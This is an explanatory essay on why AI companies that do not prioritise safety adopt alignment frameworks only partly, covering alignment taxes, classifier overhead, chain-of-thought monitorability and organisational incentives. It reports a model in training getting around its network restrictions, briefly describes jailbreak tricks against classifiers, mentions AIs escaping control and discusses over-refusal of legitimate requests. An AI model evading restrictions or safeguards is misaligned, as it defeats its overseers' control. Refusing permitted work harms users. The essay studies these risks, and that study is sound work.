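# Why companies that do not prioritise safety fail to adopt alignment frameworks

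## What an alignment framework is, and what it means to adopt one

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, and of checking that it does. Companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to devise training methods, write policies and run reviews for this purpose. Whether a company uses their work depends at least as much on executives, budgets and launch dates as on the quality of the research.

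An alignment framework is a training method, a release policy or a review process meant to make an AI system do what its developers and users intend, and to show that it does.

### Three kinds of framework

The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers that a language model has written to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a score, r, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Maximising r alone tends to produce odd text that the reward model scores highly, so engineers usually maximise r − βD, where D measures how far the language model has drifted from its starting point and β sets how heavily drift counts against it. The method is product development to the extent that raters favour answers customers like, and alignment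 to the extent that they favour honesty or refusals of dangerous requests. It is usually some of both, which probably helps to explain why companies adopted it so readily.

The method also needs a target. OpenAI publishes its own as the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the changes and said it was exploring new training methods, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

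A release policy sets what a company may do with a model based on the model's capabilities. It relies mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, measured by tests, above which the company must have particular safeguards in place before it goes further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability that could cause severe harm, including biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under a similar rule, which appears in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft may deploy models that it rates as low or medium risk with appropriate safeguards, but models that it rates as high or critical risk need further review and mitigation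 first.

In a review process, a person or committee examines a product before it launches. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a large one. Employees answer a few factual questions about what they are building, and software uses the answers to assign requirements. Nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through review between July 2025 and June 2026. A stricter track, for systems that could injure people, restrict their human rights or affect their legal status or life chances, handled more than 450 cases in the same period. One of these cases was Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for its user. Its developers added a rule that the user must approve any action that sends or changes content, unless the original instructions already gave permission. Microsoft released it to a limited programme in March 2026 and to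 everyone in June.

In practice, these kinds overlap. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, combines containment during research, alignment tests around internal use and safeguards for public release. The distinction still matters because each kind burdens different people. A training method makes work for the engineers who train the model, a review process makes work for product teams, and a release policy, if enforced, burdens the executives who wanted the launch.

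### Four degrees of adoption

Adopting a framework means using it in real decisions, and companies do this to different degrees. At the lowest degree, the company has announced the framework and done little else. At the second, it has given the framework staff and compute (the processing capacity used to train and run models). For example, Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects in late 2026. At the third, the company uses the framework in daily work, and Microsoft's 2,500 processed review cases are decent evidence of this. At the highest, the company follows the framework even when that means giving up something it wants.

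Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, publish identical policies. If a model's hacking ability passes a set level, the company will not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to break its safeguards. Each company hires thirty people, who test every model's hacking ability. Each company's first three models score below the set level and launch on schedule.

An outsider who watched all three launches would have learned nothing about which company was committed to its policy, because committed and uncommitted companies both launch when the policy permits it.

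Then both companies' fourth models exceed the level. Testers break the safeguards within a day, the repair will take two months, and a competitor is about to launch. Alder waits and loses a large contract. Birch's executives decide that the test was unrepresentative, launch on time and promise the repair in an update. Only Alder has adopted the policy in the fullest sense, though until that week Birch had the same document, headcount and routine. Sociologists call this gap between formal policy and practice "decoupling".

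The real case closest to Alder's is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI held back in September 2026 after its own researchers raised concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". That month OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around its network restrictions, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The halt was expensive, but because it was a response to an incident, it is weaker evidence about adoption than a delay caused by a standing release rule.

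Cost is harder to judge than the Alder story suggests. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its stock-market debut, Anthropic said it was holding back the general release of new advanced models and delaying the start of training for its next one by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), yet the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). An executive who suspects that investors will welcome caution is giving up less than one who expects them to sell, so the cost that matters for judging adoption is the one the decision-makers expected, and outsiders can only guess at that.

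### Leadership that does not prioritise safety

By the same reasoning, a company's leadership does not prioritise safety if it usually chooses a launch, revenue or speed when these conflict with safety. Executives' public statements and private feelings do not affect whether they meet this definition. A single bad launch or good delay is not enough to classify them, because the definition concerns what they usually choose.

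This definition leaves unclear who decides whether a conflict existed. An executive who sincerely thinks a risk is negligible sees nothing to trade off. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes disagreements about how likely the danger is from disagreements about values, such as when a company counts commercial gains that the people pressing it on safety do not. Evidence can shift the first kind of disagreement but will do much less to the second. Both can lead to the same launch, so outsiders cannot tell from the launch alone which kind was behind it.

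In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described four regimes that help place such companies. The regimes differ in how much care a developer is able and willing to take.

- In the safety case regime, the developer holds itself to a standard that would make overall risk minimal if every developer did the same. Shlegeris's version is a chance below 1% that the developer's AIs escape in their first year of deployment, and below 5% if the model is trying fairly hard to get past the safeguards. He thinks it likely that competition will keep companies from holding to this.
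- The rushed reasonable developer takes the risk seriously but is in such a hurry that it cannot apply measures carefully or err on the side of caution.
- The rushed unreasonable developer is bad at applying safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- In the existential war regime, the developer is fighting an enemy and is indifferent between losing to that enemy and losing control to AI, so it accepts far more risk.

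Leadership that does not prioritise safety belongs mostly with the rushed unreasonable developer. A reasonable developer with a rival close behind may also choose speed most of the time, so a definition based only on choices would include it too. The two should still differ in other ways. According to Redwood Research, a reasonable developer takes the measures that add the most safety for the resources they require, and it tends to put more into safety when its position improves. Time pressure alone therefore doesn't explain why a company would skip even the measures that require few resources, or use a comfortable lead entirely for its next product.

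Greenblatt (2025) later graded the possibilities by political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. In his Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for alignment work. In Plan D, a small internal team works on alignment with limited compute. Safety staff under the leadership defined above are in roughly this position.

### The argument in five premises

Why would a framework stall in such a company? One explanation runs as follows.

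1. A framework costs the company something.
2. Company incentives reward people for avoiding that cost.
3. Safety staff lack the authority to impose it.
4. Persuasion wins mainly the cheap parts.
5. Leaving seldom changes the decision.

So, without outside pressure, adoption stops at what is cheap.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in 2026 adds about 20% in compute overhead. Researchers call any such extra cost an alignment tax. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) states the usual worry, that a company paying a large tax loses out to one that pays none, and disputes part of it.

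The framework's cost and the company's incentives together give the company a motive to avoid adopting it. The other premises rule out the ways employees might overcome that motive: ordering the company to comply, persuading it, or quitting. "Cheap" refers to convenience as well as money, because Shlegeris expects such a company to roll back any measure that makes other people's work harder, however little compute it needs.

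Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because leaders could choose to accept the burden without being forced or persuaded. The argument therefore applies only to companies whose leaders do not make that choice, and it does not establish how many such companies there are. The pauses of late 2026 look like evidence that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic do make it, but both companies were under outside pressure at the time. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and Beaumont notes that OpenAI announced its delay the day before AI executives were to meet President Trump.

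### The view that invention is the hard part

Some people who follow the field think this explanation starts in the wrong place, because nearly all of the difficulty is in inventing a method that works. They believe the leaders of AI companies have serious private doubts about the safety of what they are building, and strong selfish reasons to prevent a catastrophe that would affect them too. These leaders would probably use a method that clearly worked, especially if its inventors did not mind who got the credit. But safety staff can currently offer only techniques that work partially and that determined attackers get around. Declining to delay a product for one of these is a judgement about the technique, and does not necessarily show indifference to safety.

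Some evidence supports this view. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post from 2023, estimated that there were about 300 full-time technical safety researchers, against perhaps 100,000 or more people working on machine learning. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff were then on its scalable alignment team, which the post attributed to a shortage of good candidates rather than to bad faith. Company leaders' statements also support the view. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", a passage that appears in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI has said that it would rather forgo superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than risk losing control of it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від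 надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI's admission about the Model Spec describes a company that has decided how its models should behave but cannot yet train them to behave that way.

If adoption is defined by a company's choices, the statements count for little. The staffing point is stronger, but Anthropic reassigned more than 100 engineers at once, which suggests that by 2026 much of the shortage came from leaders' decisions about where to assign people.

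Both views predict that companies will adopt a method that is cheap and works, and pass over one that is expensive and doesn't. They disagree about a method that works but is expensive. If invention is the hard part, leaders will pay for such a method, whereas if the five premises hold, leaders who do not prioritise safety will adopt only the cheap part of it. The claim that companies "would use a method that worked" doesn't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't specify how much the method costs.

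OpenAI's monitoring is close to such a case, because the company accepted a substantial overhead. But it did so in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI stressed its new measures were not simply a reaction to that incident, but outsiders have no good way to check this.

Shlegeris argued in *Ten people on the inside* that too much safety planning in his own field assumes a responsible developer with a substantial lead, and that researchers should do more work on techniques a reluctant company would tolerate. Planners could come to make this assumption because an employee who accurately described how little delay her company would accept would make it sound reckless, and campaigners who openly discussed modest measures might fear that they would then get nothing more. Shlegeris has since partly moved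 away from his own advice. In the later Redwood Research post, he still expects techniques that require little from companies to matter, but he worries that thinking from the company's side had biased him towards making the best of weak influence, and he now leans more towards pushing companies to accept bigger sacrifices.

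## What a framework costs the company that uses it

The first of the five premises is that a framework costs the company something, known as an alignment tax. The earliest use of the phrase in Wiktionary's entry for it is from an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on alignment, at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued in 2017 that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as broadly capable as a person, adds significant development time.

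An owner wants an AI that is competent and robustly tries to do what he wants. Christiano worried that if the owner can't fully have both, he may give up some of the alignment. *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano's breakdown of the field, applies the tax to making an AI try to do what people want but not to making it competent, presumably because companies would pay for competence anyway.

The reference entry *Alignment tax* gives Christiano's two responses to the tax. The first is to get companies to accept it, by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them coordinate so that they all can. The second is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that people already know how to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Ordering, persuading and regulating companies belong to the first response, and most technical research belongs to the second.

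### Putting a price on it

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay he wrote soon after ChatGPT's release.

- A performance tax is a drop in some ability compared with an unaligned version of the same model.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who give feedback.
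- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model, one that has only learned to predict text, into one that is aligned enough to release.

In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) had earlier made a similar distinction between performance, cost and date, and pointed out that their importance depends on the contest. If the first AI past some threshold could improve itself so fast that its owner won everything, a project that took 100 days longer would lose even if its system were twice as capable at half the price. In a slow contest over decades, the same delay would hardly matter, and price and performance would decide the outcome.

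Leike's most useful suggestion was a way to express lost performance as a monetary cost. Suppose an unaligned model scores Z on some task and the aligned one scores a lower Z′. The company can often make up the difference by using more compute each time it runs the aligned model. If it needs T% more compute to get back to Z, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra compute is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to the same prompt and a reward model or some other judge picks the best. A company that needs best-of-2 on every task runs its model twice as often as before, so its tax is 100%.

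Leike's other example is a company that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks. He multiplies 4 by 10% to get a tax of 40%, but for best-of-2 he counted only the extra run. Counted that way, the tax here is 30%, because out of 100 tasks, 90 need one run each and 10 need four, which makes 130 runs where the unaligned model needed 100. In general, if a share f of tasks needs n answers each, the tax is f(n − 1), ignoring the computation needed to choose between the answers. The slip doesn't affect Leike's argument, but a difference of ten points isn't trivial by his own account, since he thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers who use a model through an API can switch suppliers very easily.

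Some losses are hard to measure this way. If a model has learned to refuse a legitimate question about chemistry, asking it four times will probably produce four refusals, and no reasonable amount of computing will win back a customer who leaves as a result.

Leike's figures for the other two taxes, now mainly of historical interest, concern InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions. His "pretty rough" guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that effort would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, so the percentage should fall as models become more expensive, unless companies choose to spend more on aligning them, as Leike expected them to. Collecting the data, training the models and evaluating the results took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time he wrote, OpenAI could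 reuse enough data and code to produce a fairly good model within three months. He warned against assuming this improvement would continue, because people will struggle to judge the work of more capable models, and engineers will then need different methods and new infrastructure.

A high alignment tax can add little to a company's total costs if it applies to a small expense. Leike considers using AI systems to do the alignment research for each new model. If the computing for this would cost 1% of the new model's development budget before any tax, a 1,000% tax would add another 10% of that budget, for a total of 11%. The company can accept a rate that would make a product uncompetitive because it isn't selling this research against a rival's.

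Leike notes that even a monopolist would have reason to avoid methods with a high alignment tax, because customers value a weaker model less and every day of delay means missing sales to people who would have paid for the unaligned version.

### Pressure and inconvenience

Companies can leave a technique unused even when they would lose almost nothing on all three counts by adopting it. In October 2021, Redwood Research took questions on an online forum. One participant asked its staff to imagine that, by 2035, Redwood had built tools that made the best models far less dangerous with hardly any loss of performance, but too few of the richest companies used them. The participant asked what had happened.

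In a reply on 6 October 2021 in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*, Buck Shlegeris offered what he called a simple model. A company uses sufficiently reliable alignment techniques if the pressure to use them is greater than the inconvenience. Pressure can come from the company's leaders, employees, investors, regulators or customers. Inconvenience, for which Shlegeris listed four sources, is the trouble that remains when a technique is already competitive on performance and training cost.

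- The technique may need different tools. His deliberately silly example is having to write training code in Haskell, a programming language less prone to bugs than Python. Machine learning isn't fundamentally harder in Haskell, but all the libraries are in Python, and moving would be extremely annoying.
- It may need a more complicated process with more moving parts.
- It may need skills the organisation doesn't have. Shlegeris had the impression that machine-learning researchers dislike dealing with human labellers, and so make too little use of methods that involve them.
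- It may need capable, independent red teams (people who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses) whose concerns the company takes seriously.

Red teams seem out of place on a list of practical nuisances because they raise a question of authority as much as effort. A company can hire one in a month or two, but taking its concerns seriously means letting it interfere with other people's plans.

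Shlegeris then described three ways a company might fail to use a good technique. The company might face almost no pressure and not care. He said this would surprise him, because he thought outsiders who tried hard enough could persuade basically every existing company to do fairly easy things. The company might face some pressure and care a little, but find the technique too inconvenient. Or the technique might not be competitive, in which case even a lot of pressure might not be enough. In the same discussion, he guessed that maybe 30% of the risk of an AI accident comes from situations in which researchers had more or less solved alignment in time but companies didn't use the solution.

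The model is probably better for sorting cases than for predicting them. Neither pressure nor inconvenience has a unit, so whenever a company adopts something, anyone can say afterwards that the pressure must have outweighed the inconvenience. The model does help people decide what to work on. Shlegeris said that Redwood's research was meant to lower the inconvenience, by trying techniques out on a small scale and producing people who had already used them, and that it wasn't meant to raise the pressure. He also liked the idea of a yearly fire drill, in which researchers would apply the best current techniques to the most capable current models, so that a company building AGI could hire people who had done it before.

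A larger weakness is that the model treats a company as a single person who feels all the pressure and inconvenience. For example, a hypothetical company called Rowan is preparing an AI model that will cost $400 million a year to run. Its safety staff propose a monitor that checks the AI model's answers.

| Cost of the monitor | How it arises | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | 5% on top of $400 million | $20 million |
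| Staff time | ten engineers for six months, at $500,000 a year each | $2.5 million |
| Delay | three weeks, at $10 million a week in lost profit | $30 million |
| Total | | $52.5 million |

Now suppose researchers find a version of the monitor that adds only 1% to serving costs. The cost of running the monitor falls by 80%, from $20 million to $4 million, but Rowan's first-year total falls by less than a third, to $36.5 million. The proportional saving is much larger in the second year, when Rowan has already built the monitor and launched the model, so it pays $4 million instead of $20 million.

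The delay is the largest cost and the least certain. If customers wait three weeks, Rowan gets most of the $30 million back later. If they sign contracts with a rival, Rowan may lose several times as much. Its executives have to decide without knowing which will happen.

The proposal could easily fail over staff time, even though that is by far the smallest item. The ten engineers already work for a product manager who has a launch deadline to meet. Losing them for six months could seriously disrupt her work for the year, while the other $50 million will never appear in her budget. She may well oppose the monitor even if Rowan can easily afford it.

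### Human-feedback training, the hard case

Companies adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback very quickly, mostly because customers preferred the result, even though it took OpenAI months of work and a noticeable fraction of GPT-3's budget. It also depends on human labellers, and Shlegeris had singled out dealing with them as something researchers dislike.

Leike reports a comparison of InstructGPT with the original GPT-3 on prompts from OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out its models. Human evaluators significantly preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion, even though GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. A model about 135 times smaller is also much cheaper to run. Early versions of InstructGPT did worse on some standard tests of question answering and translation,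 but OpenAI mostly fixed this by mixing some of the original training data back in. For most customers the performance tax was negative, meaning that the aligned model worked better for them.

This is a problem for the first premise. OpenAI spent money on human feedback, but companies spend money on every feature they sell, and it is obvious why they adopt the profitable ones. The premise can support the argument only if it is about net cost, meaning what the framework costs minus what customers will pay for its effects. On that reading, it is false for human feedback, the most widely used alignment method.

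The usual argument is that customers pay for the alignment they can see. Anyone who uses a pretrained model will notice within minutes that it continues whatever text it receives, whether or not that helps the user. Customers are much less likely to notice rare failures. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 conversations. A business that tries it for 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing this happen even once. A competing model that is ten times safer will almost certainly look identical in the same trial, so its developer can't charge more for the added safety.

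Customers reward a developer even less for preventing failures they can't see. If a model has learned to write answers that only look right to the people rating them, those answers will tend to look right to customers too. Some failures also harm people other than the customer. Someone who wants help making a chemical weapon won't complain if the model provides it, but a chemistry student will complain if the model refuses to help.

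Leike's evidence fits this reply fairly well. He notes that his comparison leaves out content restrictions and other safety measures, which may carry their own performance tax. His example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with tighter restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The restrictions made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, and the competitors became more popular. Leike calls this only a correlation because the products differed in several other ways, and one such case is weak evidence.

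Large customers can ask for evidence about failures they would never observe themselves, and a single well-publicised disaster makes a rare failure visible to everyone. Society may also refuse to let a company deploy a very powerful system until it can show that the system is aligned, which would make solving alignment the way to make money. A leadership that doesn't prioritise safety would then be responding to outside pressure, from regulators or from a board worried about public anger, and not to what its customers prefer.

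A framework therefore has a net cost to the company only when it guards against failures that are rare, that are hidden or that harm someone else. These include most of the failures that safety staff worry about.

### What safeguards cost in 2025 and 2026

Filters against weapons questions are a good test of the narrower premise, since ordinary customers gain almost nothing from them directly. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its own filters, which it calls constitutional classifiers. These are separate models that monitor conversations and block harmful content. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules that allow, for instance, help with college chemistry homework but not instructions for making a banned chemical weapon.

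Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early prototype that resisted thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. An updated version did better on both. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the updated version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

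By most standards this method worked, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that its overhead and refusals "limited the deployment viability of their system". All of them work at Anthropic, including Leike, who had moved there by then. Their statement is good evidence for the premise, even though it doesn't mean that Anthropic left the classifiers unused, because it comes from researchers with every reason to want the method used, at a company that says it takes such risks seriously.

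The team's first design used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the model's answer. Attackers learned to scatter a forbidden question across a long piece of computer code, or to have the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked dangerous alone. The team then built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It caught more of these attacks but used more compute. The team next added a small classifier that screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones, roughly a tenth of the traffic, to the exchange classifier. Finally, the team replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer, so the first check adds almost no compute.

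| Design | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 23.7% on top of running the model | 13 in 695,000 attack queries |
| Exchange classifier | about 50% more than the first generation | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages | 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages with probes | over 40 times less than the exchange classifier, or about 1% on top of running the model | 1 in 198,000 |

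A serious weakness here means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The counts are too small to rank the later designs against each other, and the team changed the rewards for attackers between tests. Expert attackers outside the reward programme also defeated the two-stage design on all the questions, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The fall in overhead is much clearer. In about a year it went from nearly a quarter to around 1%, and refusals of harmless requests fell to 0.05%. Anthropic measured all of this itself and on different models, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but a change this large is unlikely to be an artefact of the measurements.

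This is Christiano's second response working about as well as anyone could hope. In Leike's terms, though, Anthropic paid a development tax to get rid of a performance tax. The paper has 29 authors, and testing the final design took more than 1,700 hours of attacks. A company that didn't prioritise safety would have had little reason to start, because the research is only worth its cost if the company was going to run the safeguard anyway. Such a company could now copy the published design for far less than Anthropic spent, although it would have to train probes for its own models. Reluctant companies may therefore get cheap safeguards only after another company has accepted expensive ones.

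OpenAI's monitoring from 2026 adds about 20% overhead, roughly as much as the first classifiers did. That overhead might fall as theirs did. But spotting an AI agent that is quietly misbehaving during a long task is probably harder than spotting a recipe for a nerve agent, so the classifiers are only a loose guide.

### The price of readable reasoning

Keeping a model's reasoning readable is another burden on the company. Many recent models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second model, the monitor, can check it for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), scores it by multiplying how often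 the monitor catches the behaviour when it occurs by how often it correctly finds nothing when it doesn't. A monitor that catches 90% of cases and correctly finds nothing in 95% of the others scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, compared with 0.25 for random guessing.

The researchers trained models of different sizes, the largest with about a hundred times the pretraining compute of the smallest. They gave all of them the same further training on mathematics, science and coding problems, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared models that reached the same ability. A small model that reasoned at length could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor.

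A company that chooses the small model incurs what OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The small model needs more computing to reach the same ability as the large one, and the company would get slightly better answers if it spent that extra computing on letting the large model think for longer. Guan and colleagues describe the capability loss as small and point out that reasoning effort is "currently a deployment choice", which means that a company could accept the tax without inventing anything.

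The results are preliminary. The team trained each model only once, so chance could explain some of the differences, and it tested ability on the same kinds of problem it had used in training. It also left waiting time out of the calculation, which matters commercially because a model that reasons for longer usually takes longer to answer. Customers notice slow answers but rarely see the misbehaviour that a monitor would have caught.

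Keeping reasoning readable may also mean turning down ways to save money or improve the product. Shorter reasoning is cheaper, but Guan and colleagues warn that penalising length during training encourages a model to compress its chain of thought, which could make it harder to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a more basic difficulty. Some experimental models reason in a continuous latent space, passing long lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of writing words. This limits what a monitor can see, even if nobody has trained the model to hide anything. Hybrid designs might keep part of the reasoning visible, but if they don't, a company that insists on readable reasoning will have to do without such models. How much it loses will depend on how good the models turn out to be, and it may only find that out when a rival releases one.

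## How company incentives work against safety work

A framework can cost a company little money and still place a heavy burden on the people who have to use it, such as the product manager who would have lost ten engineers for six months to Rowan's monitor. The second premise is that this is normal. Deadlines, budgets, promotions and share prices reward people for avoiding safety work, even if all of them would like the product to be safe.

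The most detailed evidence comes from people who tried to get large technology companies to act on AI ethics. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25 of them for 30 to 70 minutes each. Most worked or had worked in responsible AI, the industry's name for efforts to make AI products fair and accountable. The researchers included four people who worked in machine learning without that focus to learn how colleagues saw the ethics staff. The companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. The researchers also observed about 40 hours of public talks, conferences and webinars in 2022, which showed how the field presents itself but not how people behave inside companies.

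A study like this can show how an incentive works, but not how common it is. Many people declined to take part because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the sample may be missing those who would have risked the most by speaking. Ethics staff also have a motive to blame other people's incentives when their own proposals fail.

Even so, they didn't describe their colleagues as hostile. Kate, a PhD student who had worked at several companies (all the names are pseudonyms), said everyone told her they were happy to help. Ali and colleagues attribute the failure of this goodwill to the companies' product launches, performance metrics and constant reorganisation.

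### Launch dates

Checking a product for unfairness may require a new dataset, fresh labels for an old one, or several people's time. The ethics staff often had no budget for this, so they had to ask the product manager to pay for it out of the project's funds. The product manager also had to find time for it in a schedule that leaders had set to beat investors' expectations. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, said nobody was antagonistic to her suggestions, but that the teams felt pressure to get the product out.

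The timing of reviews made this worse. Interviewees had good experiences when a team consulted them while the product was still an idea, but teams often came to them after training the model and shortly before releasing it. If a reviewer objects to the training data during planning, the team can choose different data, but just before launch it has to collect new data, retrain the model and repeat its tests, and the reviewer looks like the cause of the delay. Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought early engagement would remove most of the anger, and wondered why teams came to review so late. One plausible reason is that a manager with a deadline gains little by asking early for advice that might add work, and by the last week a reviewer can't realistically ask for much.

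One of the four outsiders was Siva, a director at a large technology company. He said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, because small teams couldn't audit every product and each product team had its own standards, launch reviews and launch metrics. He also said he had never noticed an ethical problem near or after a launch, which he attributed to the company being "well-managed". Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

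Siva may have been right that a small team can't audit everything, but he judged the need for outside review by the results of his own reviews, which would have found a fairness problem only if someone had designed them to look for one. Nothing in his account suggests that he lost anything by not asking for outside review. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but most of those who replied can't have been resisting such a team, because they didn't know of one.

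Vice-presidents could have overruled the product managers. But Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes none of them was willing to back her team in delaying someone else's launch, because people at the top had no incentive to.

### Headline metrics

Many technology companies organise work around a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users, and give each team smaller targets that support it. Managers then judge employees by how much they contribute. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, said that quarterly goals get in the way of doing a good job, however much people want to do one. Early in his career, someone told him that getting a chief executive to adopt a North Star metric for ethics or fairness would change everything.

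Without such a metric, ethics staff have to translate harm into the numbers the company already uses. James, a PhD student, interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team studied whether to add features that slow users down. He said the team had to prove that the company would lose more money without these features than with them. He never saw anyone do this while he was there, and the company's data systems weren't built for it.

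In an invented example, friction costs a company $5 million a year in lost revenue, which an experiment can confirm within weeks. Without friction, the company has a 1% chance each year of a scandal costing $1 billion, which is an expected loss of $10 million a year. If friction removes that risk, it is worth twice what it costs. But even without friction, the company has an 82% chance of going 20 years without the scandal, so it will probably never learn from its own history that the risk was real. A manager who adds friction will bring in $5 million less every year and will almost certainly have changed jobs before anyone finds out whether she was right. The calculation also leaves out any harm that the company doesn't end up paying for.

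Product teams often assumed that any change to improve fairness would make their models less accurate, but Dave said he hadn't found this to be true in practice. This complicates the first premise, since people may resist a framework that would have almost no downside for them. It fits the second premise well, because a manager whose targets depend on accuracy has good reason to avoid even a small risk of reducing it.

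For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019, 21 of them in the United States. They chose people whose work directly affected products, including engineers, lawyers, product managers and marketing staff, and excluded those who only did research. Most interviewees said that one of their biggest challenges was the lack of metrics that captured the effect of their work. Companies most commonly measured them on delivering work that brought in revenue, and those in product teams often had to express their results as clicks, new users or customers lost. Some thought that misleading metrics did more damage than having none.

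In the same study, Rakova and colleagues found that most companies were reactive, acting most often in response to disastrous press coverage. Some interviewees used this by asking in meetings "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to the American investigative news organisation. The question works because bad press would make a harm to outsiders harmful to the company too. It is probably less useful for harms that a journalist couldn't discover or wouldn't understand.

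A few organisations in the study did better by reviewing their systems for risks before problems arose and making responsible AI an explicit part of people's paid jobs. Leaders can evidently change these incentives, so the second premise describes what companies tend to do when their leaders do not intervene.

Metrics also discourage teams from following one cheap and effective recommendation, which is not to build a feature. Several people Ali and colleagues interviewed described problems that a team could best have solved by not using AI for the feature. But Rakova and colleagues heard that companies rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not a product needed them. Under those incentives, an engineer would struggle to win a promotion by persuading her team to drop a feature.

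### Reorganisations

Large technology companies often move people between teams and managers. James had three managers during a three-month internship. He couldn't find out what earlier employees had learned, which would have helped him avoid repeating their projects. He described the reorganisations as an extension of the company's product testing, in which managers changed something slightly, watched the metrics, and changed it again.

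Reorganisations are stressful for product teams too, but they probably do more harm to safety work. A product manager's power comes with the job, so whoever holds that job next month will control the same budget and schedule. The ethics staff mostly had no such power. They relied on colleagues who trusted them, sympathetic middle managers, and knowing whom to invite to a meeting. These relationships take months to build, and a reorganisation can destroy them in a day without anyone intending it.

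The evidence that reorganisations hinder safety work is weaker than the evidence about launches and metrics. Several interviewees mentioned frequent reorganisations, but the most striking example comes from one intern's summer. Reorganisations can also strengthen safety work, as when Anthropic reassigned engineers to safety projects.

### Testers who are supposed to lose

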